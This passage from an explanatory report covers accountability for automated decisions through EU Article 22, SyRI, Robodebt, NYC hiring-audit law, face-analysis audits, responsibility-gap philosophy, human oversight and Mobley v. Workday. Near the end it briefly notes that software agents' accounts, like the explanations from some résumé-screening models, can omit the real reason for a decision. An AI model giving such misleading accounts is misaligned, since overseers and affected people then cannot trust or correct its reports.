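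Until recently, a credit bureau could also avoid answering for a refused loan by saying that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under a prohibition, an organisation needs a valid exception even if nobody complains. If Article 22 were only a right that people could invoke, their protection would depend largely on whether they knew about the decision and had the energy to object.

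The amendments had not taken effect by mid-October 2026, when Rijo described Article 22 in its original form. They are very unlikely to be in force by December. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to any change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a Council draft appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22. The AI part of the package moved faster, reaching a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

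The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, organisations there may automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data.

### A court that could not see the system

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. From 2015, Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It linked records that different government bodies held on the residents of a chosen neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including employment, debts, education and health insurance. According to the State, the system gave people points for each warning sign, with more for rarer signs, and marked anyone whose total passed a threshold as a potential hit. Government analysts checked the hits and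 filed risk reports on those that seemed worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the law didn't require anyone to tell the person concerned.

At the end of 2016, a coalition of civil society groups filed a freedom of information request about SyRI. It received only part of what it asked for, and sued in 2018. The State described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies in existing records, while the coalition believed it used deep learning. The State would not disclose the risk model even to the judges, because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the State's description.

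Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and a government that intrudes on it must show that the intrusion is necessary and proportionate. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify new methods of detection. But they could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate, because they could not see the warning signs or the model and the law provided no other safeguard to make up for this secrecy. They also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased connections based on low income or an immigrant background, because it used risk profiles and could process so much data. The State had used it only in what it called problem districts, which the judges did not consider unlawful in itself. In February 2020 they ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

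This reasoning lets courts rule on a system they can't inspect, because human rights law required the State to justify its intrusion and the claimants didn't have to prove that SyRI had harmed anyone. It may not work as well against a private company, since someone suing an employer usually has to produce some evidence of harm first.

The public also learned little from the ruling. The judges did not decide whether SyRI discriminated or breached Article 22. They refused to order the State to destroy the data or disclose its models, pointing the coalition to a separate procedure for disclosure, and people with risk reports on file still had no explanation.

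Two well-known writers had joined the case as individuals, partly to attract publicity. The judges rejected their claims because neither could show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Almost nobody could have shown one, since the authorities didn't have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data. The case could still proceed because Dutch law also lets organisations sue in the general interest.

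### A lawsuit before and after a public inquiry

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system divided those figures evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

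Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, that income would reduce it to zero. The system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owes nothing.

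The government then required her to explain the discrepancy. If she couldn't provide enough information, perhaps because a former employer had closed, the debt stood. The government could recover it from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the final compensation. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The government also had legal advice that the practice was unlawful. It continued, since a ruling on one person's debt did not oblige it to stop sending letters to everyone else.

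A class action in November 2019 covered the whole group, and the government ended the scheme that month. The parties settled for about A$112 million in 2021, when the claimants still lacked many of the documents showing what officials had known.

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, began work in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It made thousands of documents public, including many that the government had not handed over in the lawsuit. Two members of the class action used these documents to seek an appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. This claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or recklessly ignored that possibility, and was at least reckless about the harm it might cause.

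The government settled again in 2025 before a court could hear the appeal, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the A$112 million, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid money can generally choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, and others can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

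The royal commission also made findings about named people. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had received advice that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said that it would not. The commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had changed. It also found that a later minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using welfare recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

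A royal commission cannot punish anyone, so the robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports findings of serious corrupt conduct against two of them. The NACC found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, whom Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* names as Morrison, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino and Kathryn Campbell.

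The result for Campbell was different under the public service's code of conduct. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that an Australian Public Service Commission taskforce found 97 breaches by 12 current and former public servants. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including a failure to ensure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme.

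The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation. The power to demand answers can therefore make it harder to punish the person who gives them. An inquiry is well suited to finding out how a scheme happened, but a government that also wants prosecutions has to plan for them separately. The government, not the officials, paid the compensation, using public money.

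### Required audits in New York

The Dutch data protection authority could investigate Uber and fine it hundreds of millions of euros. New York City's regulator has much less power over hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results online and notify applicants that it uses the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same comparison of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. But the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out.

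For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these audits in late 2023 the way a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants.

The study suggests widespread lawbreaking but can't prove it, because outsiders don't know how much weight each employer gives its software. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two firms use the same program to score résumés. At the first, the score counts for 40% of the decision and the interview for 35%. At the second, the score counts for 35% and the interview for 40%. Only the first firm needs an audit.

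An employer that has posted nothing might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. They contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

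The published results are suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. In a companion study, however, people who work in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fail that test. Some of these people had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be rational, since a rejected applicant could use a bad ratio as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. The penalty for posting nothing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and an employer pays it only if the city takes action.

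The city seldom knew when to act because enforcement depends on complaints. *Null Compliance* reports that the law gives the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to investigate on its own initiative. Applicants cannot sue under the law, and they have little to complain about if they don't know that software assessed them. When the study came out, its researchers knew of no complaints.

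In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, which failed to route 75% of them to the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer might have broken the law.

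The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, but the comptroller has limited power to make the city follow them. City & State (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented the recommendations he made in 2023 about its own use of AI.

The private auditors who test the software also have limited power. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to an algorithm or what evidence to collect. Most employers lease their software, and neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually see the supplier's training data. An auditor may therefore report a bad ratio but be unable to find the cause.

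### Public audits of face analysis

Researchers and journalists can rarely force a company to do anything, but they can embarrass it. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini measured what companies did after a public audit named them.

The original audit, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but many on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added software from Amazon and Kairos.

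| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The improvements were large and came within months of the first audit's publication. Microsoft and Face++ did far better in the second test than the two companies that had received no publicity, although IBM led Kairos by only about five percentage points.

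Still, the comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvement. The first audit had not measured Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved as well, from a worse starting point. The comparison covered only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which to name. Face analysis was also improving quickly at the time. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the first audit had used, so they may have improved more on this test than in ordinary use. And labeling gender more accurately does not necessarily make software better at identifying a suspect, or mean that the police should use it.

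The timing and size of the changes still make it likely that the audit had some effect. It had advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Anyone could buy access to the software, the error was easy to understand, and customers could switch to a competitor. Publicity would probably put less pressure on a welfare agency whose claimants can't go anywhere else.

### What makes a forum effective

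A forum needs access to evidence, the expertise to understand it, the power to impose a consequence, and an affordable way for people to complain. These are often split among different bodies. Before SyRI became law, the Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, both criticised the plan. They had the expertise to see the problem but no power to stop it. The two houses of parliament could have stopped it, but both passed the legislation without a debate. Only a lawsuit several years later brought the same objections before someone who could act on them.

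Access to evidence can be of little use if the forum has to trust what the actor provides. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, well before the scheme ended, but Wilson misled the investigation. According to Beach, the royal commission found that deception had shaped the ombudsman's report. A misled forum may do harm, because the actor can cite its report as proof that an independent body has examined the system. An investigator who can demand the original documents and question several witnesses separately is harder to fool.

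People can question an automated decision knowledgeably without being able to read code. The judges in The Hague could ask how the State had validated its warning signs, and the answer would have mattered whatever kind of algorithm SyRI used. Anyone with a payslip could check the averaging, and government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. New York's department, however, needed technical help to review bias audits, and the city had an office that could have provided it.

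The burden of complaining is easy to underestimate because most of it isn't financial. Under Robodebt, people had to explain a discrepancy the government had created, sometimes using records that were years old. In New York, the students often failed to find an employer's audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, even though they were trained and had nothing to lose. A job applicant would also risk annoying a potential employer.

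Groups can cover costs that individuals can't. The Dutch coalition brought its case without having to find a person on SyRI's register, and the court ordered the State to pay 3,250.51 euros towards its costs, a sum based on a standard scale of fees. In Australia, a commercial funder supported the appeal and received A$35 million from the compensation, while each of the eight people who led the cases received A$20,000 or A$25,000 for their time and expenses. Some claimants objected to the size of the funder's share, but without the funder the appeal might not have gone ahead, and the compensation might have stayed at the original A$112 million.

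Even a well-funded group case depends on people coming forward. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 433,000 people had unlawful debts, but only about 125,000 registered for the new compensation. The first settlement had not required registration. Some people probably decided that A$1,000 wasn't worth the trouble, and others may never have read the notice. One objector argued that the people who most needed the money were the least likely to understand that they had to register. An organisation that already has a list of everyone it has wronged could pay them at least the basic amount without waiting for a claim.

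Having several forums also causes problems. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell coined the phrase "multiple accountabilities disorder" for organisations that try to satisfy conflicting expectations and end up satisfying none. If a company answers to a privacy regulator, an equality regulator and a court, one may require it to delete data that another wants it to keep. In the Dutch and Australian cases, however, the larger problem was that the early forums failed and the later ones took years to make up for it. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the first debts.

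## Can anyone be responsible for what a learning system does?

A royal commission could name the people behind Robodebt because officials had chosen its averaging rule and could work out what the rule would do. The developers of a learned model may be as surprised by a result as the person it harms. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases nobody is responsible, meaning that nobody deserves blame for the harm.

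### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The problem of assigning responsibility for what computers do is older than machine learning. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. Helen Nissenbaum used the case in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues revised her account of these barriers for systems that learn from data.

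The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose mistake caused a harm. In 1996 the contributors were mainly the programmers who wrote different parts of the software, the hardware makers and their managers. A learned model adds the people who defined the task, collected the training data, chose the type of model and monitored it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained. If a city adapts one to screen welfare claims and it proves biased, the company may be at fault for not saying what the model was suitable for, or the city for not testing it on claimants. Cooper and colleagues consider this a technical problem that people can solve.

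Developers have long excused errors as bugs, which every large program contains. The excuse is more plausible for a learned model, because even a good model makes mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. A hospital that uses it on 10,000 scans should expect about 600 errors. The developers can describe all 600 as expected, and if there are 900, they can call the other 300 a bug. Either way, a patient whose tumour the software missed gets no answer. But somebody decided that 600 errors were acceptable, and must justify that decision even if nobody could have prevented a particular error.

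People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add that people can blame the mathematics. In their view, Northpointe did this when it answered ProPublica by pointing to the conflict between different measures of fairness. That conflict is real, as Chouldechova's equation shows, but it doesn't determine which measure a company should satisfy. Developers can use randomness as a similar excuse. Changing only the order of a tumour-detection model's training examples can noticeably change its performance, so a developer might blame chance for a missed tumour. But the developer could have trained the model several times and compared the results.

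The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Suppliers now also cite trade secrets to refuse outside audits, and some blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

They don't regard these barriers as fixed properties of software. Many computer scientists treated discrimination as a fault that developers should find and correct, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable error. Whether an excuse works therefore depends partly on what other experts, customers and courts will accept.

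### Matthias's responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to find the person responsible. Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that sometimes there is nobody to find. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning system can't predict or control everything it does, because some of its behaviour comes from what it has learned.
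3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harms that learning systems cause.

The argument also assumes that the machine can't be responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up machines like this, so it would have to find another way to deal with the responsibility gap.

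The first premise is too strong if it requires control at the moment of the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had lost control by then, but knew about the risk when deciding to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians. Choosing to use an unpredictable system is also an act within someone's control. A city that lets a model stop welfare payments can't foresee each error, but it knows there will be errors and decides to go ahead.

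The comparison works best when the risk was unreasonable. Everyone who drives takes some risk of hitting a cyclist, and few people would blame a careful driver whose first seizure came without warning. Losing control is no excuse by itself, but someone who had good reasons to use a well-tested system may not deserve blame for a rare error. According to the chapter, a gap in responsibility may still remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

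The second premise is truer of some systems than others. Matthias's lift keeps learning in use, but many models used to make decisions about people stop learning before anyone relies on them. Amsterdam could run Smart Check on a year of applications and count the model's mistakes before it affected any applicant.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the reply that people can at least predict errors statistically. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But for an organisation that makes thousands of decisions, the overall error rate matters. If a city screens 20,000 honest claimants with a false positive rate of 2%, it can expect to flag about 400 of them wrongly. Even without knowing which ones, it can decide whether 400 is too many, hire enough staff to check the flags and keep paying people in the meantime.

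Another of his examples, software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, supports this reply. The designers made it err on the side of finding cancer, since a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed tumour. Matthias says they did the best they could and aren't responsible for the false alarms. They may not deserve blame, but they did choose which kind of error to allow, and a patient with a false diagnosis could reasonably ask them to justify that choice.

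That leaves the kinds of harm that careful people would not have thought to test for. Such harms surely occur, but some harms that look unforeseeable could have been foreseen. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm probably never meant to disadvantage Black patients. But it confirmed the bias on its own data after outsiders pointed it out, so it could have made the same comparison earlier.

### Doubts about the gap

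In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is clearly to blame for her carelessness. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took due care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe a case in which careful people would be to blame for harm from an ordinary machine, but not for the same harm from an autonomous one.

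He also argues that such narrow gaps would do little damage. The main fear is that developers who expect to escape blame will stop being careful, but those developers would be to blame for their carelessness, so the gap would not protect them. It may also be fair to make people pay for harm they caused without being at fault.

This is a good answer to Matthias, but Königs makes the case easier by having one engineer design, program and operate the vehicle. In a real organisation, each person may take reasonable care over their own part while nobody checks how the parts work together. Königs deliberately sets aside this problem of many hands, although it is probably a more common reason why nobody answers for an automated decision. The threat of blame will keep developers careful only if somebody can find out that they were careless.

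Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody can believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it, just as it makes no sense to speak of calamities that don't bother anyone. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "gap". Königs says that if a gap is a lack of responsibility where there ought to be some, then his claim is that gaps don't exist.

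Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), his approach is corrective and forward-looking. That makes it sensible for an organisation to follow after an error, but it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame.

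Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that there are several gaps. All four could arise in the city that wrongly stopped a woman's welfare payments:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly blame any person for the error.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved don't understand the system well enough to explain their own part in the decision to her.
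- **Public accountability:** officials can't explain the decision to the city council or to citizens.
- **Active responsibility:** the developers and officials don't see preventing such errors as their job, or lack the means to do it.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. The other gaps can exist even when somebody is plainly to blame. A city can do a lot to close them without deciding who is to blame, by keeping better records, training its clerks and making a named official responsible for errors.

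The philosopher John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some moral choices are tragic because no option satisfies every serious claim. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. She may feel guilty for years even if she chose well, and letting a machine choose could spare her. But somebody still has to decide which rule the machine follows, and the family of the patient who dies has good reason to ask about it. The argument is also weaker for welfare or hiring, where most wrongful decisions are ordinary mistakes that somebody could have corrected.

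### Taking responsibility without fault

Someone who isn't to blame for a harm may still owe something to the people it affects. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most people would be shocked if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, a response Susan Wolf calls "appalling". She thinks a decent person accepts responsibility for more than they are strictly at fault for, much as a generous person gives more than they owe.

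David Enoch argues that people can make themselves responsible by choice, just as they can bind themselves with a promise, and that they sometimes have a duty to do so. For example, a parent might take responsibility for a window that their child broke. Maximilian Kiener applied this idea to AI in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022). He argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, even after the harm has happened, but he rejected a proposal that military commanders should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do.

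In a later article, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that many people are answerable whether or not they volunteer. People are answerable, even if they are not at fault, if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The lorry driver meets both conditions, so he owes the child's family an explanation and an assurance that he took care, even though they have no grounds to blame him.

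In Kiener's AI example, Carol designed a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they make the car skid and crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may have to answer too. He therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

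But taking responsibility can be an empty gesture. A chief executive can announce that he takes full responsibility and keep his job and his bonus. Kiener accepts that the lorry driver need only say that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. This might comfort a family if the driver is visibly distressed, but from a company's lawyers it would sound like a refusal to answer. And if 20 people owe the welfare claimant an explanation, she may hear about 20 small, reasonable decisions and still not know why her payments stopped.

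Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that can act on the answer, which helps to distinguish an account from an empty gesture. Accepting responsibility is worth more before a system goes into use than afterwards. If an official signs for the city's model knowing that she will have to explain its errors to the council, she has a strong reason to test it first. Under Kiener's separation of answerability from blame, the council can demand her explanation without first proving that she did anything wrong.

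### Blaming the nearest human

If nobody has accepted responsibility in advance, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

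In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and had built the system whose mistakes she was supposed to catch.

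Britain's Post Office scandal involved accounting software that did not learn from data. From 1999, the Post Office installed Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Faults in Horizon could make it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including in cases brought by other prosecutors. In 2010, a judge sentenced Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

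The law of evidence made Horizon hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters therefore had to find evidence of faults in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held its technical records. The courts trusted the computer and blamed its users, whereas Nissenbaum had worried that people would blame the computer to protect themselves.

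In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and legislation overturned hundreds more in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

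The presumption makes even less sense for a learned model. The tumour software with 94% accuracy gets 6% of scans wrong even when it is working properly, so proof that it was working properly doesn't establish that it was right about a particular patient. A court would need to know the error rate for similar cases and what other evidence supports the result.

An article on AIhub adds that people in a moral crumple zone also do much of the work that prevents failures, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. Similarly, many sub-postmasters paid for Horizon's false shortfalls out of their own savings, which made the accounts balance and helped to hide the faults.

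### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Organisations often defend an automated decision by saying that a person checked it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for such checks. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They often accept wrong results, and when they overrule an algorithm, they frequently make the decision worse. Green argued that human oversight creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability.

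More recent experiments mostly support him. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment shows that expertise helps, but not enough to make a doctor a dependable check on the software. Because the researchers planted the errors, it can't show how many mistakes doctors miss in practice.

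Reviewers can also adopt a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates. Participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. An employer whose managers make every final decision could therefore still discriminate.

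The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent national scandal over childcare benefits had made them more aware of discrimination. Even if people defer equally to algorithms and human experts, they may still miss errors made by either.

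In a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. A human reviewer is therefore most likely to help when they have information the system lacks, for example that a driver took a detour because the road was closed.

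An organisation could measure how well its reviewers do by planting known errors among real cases. If the city's model wrongly flags 400 honest claimants and its clerks catch 30% of these errors, 280 people still lose their payments. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using it, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both. This would move the burden from the clerks to the people who design their jobs. If a clerk has two minutes per file, can't see why the model flagged someone and has to defend every disagreement to a manager, it is unfair to blame the clerk for missed errors.

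### Whether software could be accountable

Some researchers would give software itself a part in accountability. Kun compares powerful AI with the King of England before the Magna Carta of 1215, which allowed 25 barons to hold the king to account. His steps for holding AI to account largely match Bovens's, but he adds a final step of updating the AI, because he thinks accountability is meant to improve future conduct. Although he calls the AI the agent, he would have a responsible party, such as a developer or a policymaker, answer the forum's questions.

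In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask how a software agent (a program that acts by itself) could account for its actions and demand the same from other agents or people. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent asks a delivery company's agent why some medicine arrived late. The delivery agent replies that a road was closed, and the scheduling agent sends it a better plan for next time. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to prioritize goals for which it could face a sanction. They also think such exchanges could help agents to learn and to spread standards.

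This could make large groups of agents easier to manage, and the exchanges would leave useful records for human investigators. But an agent will avoid sanctions only if its designers built it to, and they decide how strongly. An agent's account may also leave out the real reason for a decision, as the explanations from the résumé-screening models did. Cranefield and Oren don't present their agents as a replacement for human accountability, and they deliberately leave aside the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

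Blaming software is harder to make sense of than correcting it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that holding today's systems morally responsible would be absurd, because praise and punishment can't affect them physically or mentally. The paper leaves open whether future systems could be responsible, using a thought experiment in which a scientist gradually replaces all of a person's cells with microchips that do the same job. If the person could still feel pain afterwards, a robot might one day feel pain too. Feeling pain wouldn't be enough for moral responsibility, though, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

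Blaming software risks shielding the people behind it. Cooper and colleagues object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it directs attention to the technology and away from its developers, owners and operators. Air Canada, for example, argued in its defence that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that laypeople hold both people and AI responsible, so the public might find such a defence persuasive.

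Making software a legal person, which people could sue in its own right, could also leave the people it harms without compensation. Companies are legal persons too, which makes it easier to sue them, but a company has directors who can testify, and it usually has assets. If a business could turn its software into a separate legal person with no assets, someone who won a case against the software would collect nothing. A law could require the business to insure the software or set money aside for claims, but the business would then be paying for the harm anyway. It would be simpler to let people sue the business directly.

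## How the law divides responsibility between makers and users

Anyone who wants to sue over an automated decision has to choose which business to sue. The developer of software that screens job applications can say it never rejected anyone, and the employer using it can say it doesn't know how the software scored people. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in February 2023. The court has ruled on whom the applicants can sue and what evidence they can get, but not on whether Workday's software discriminates.

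### Derek Mobley's applications

Many large employers use Workday's platform to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his allegations in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and that every one had turned him down. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he said he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He allegedly applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

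Mobley alleges that Workday's software rejected him, that it had learned from biased data, and that it could infer his race and age from details such as his college and graduation year. Some employers also made him take personality tests, and he argues that people with depression tend to do worse on these.

A rejection sent at two in the morning is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show which rule the software applied. A simple requirement the employer set could have produced the same email just as quickly. Workday denies the allegations. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the technology "looks only at job qualifications" and makes no hiring decisions.

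### When a supplier is the employer's agent

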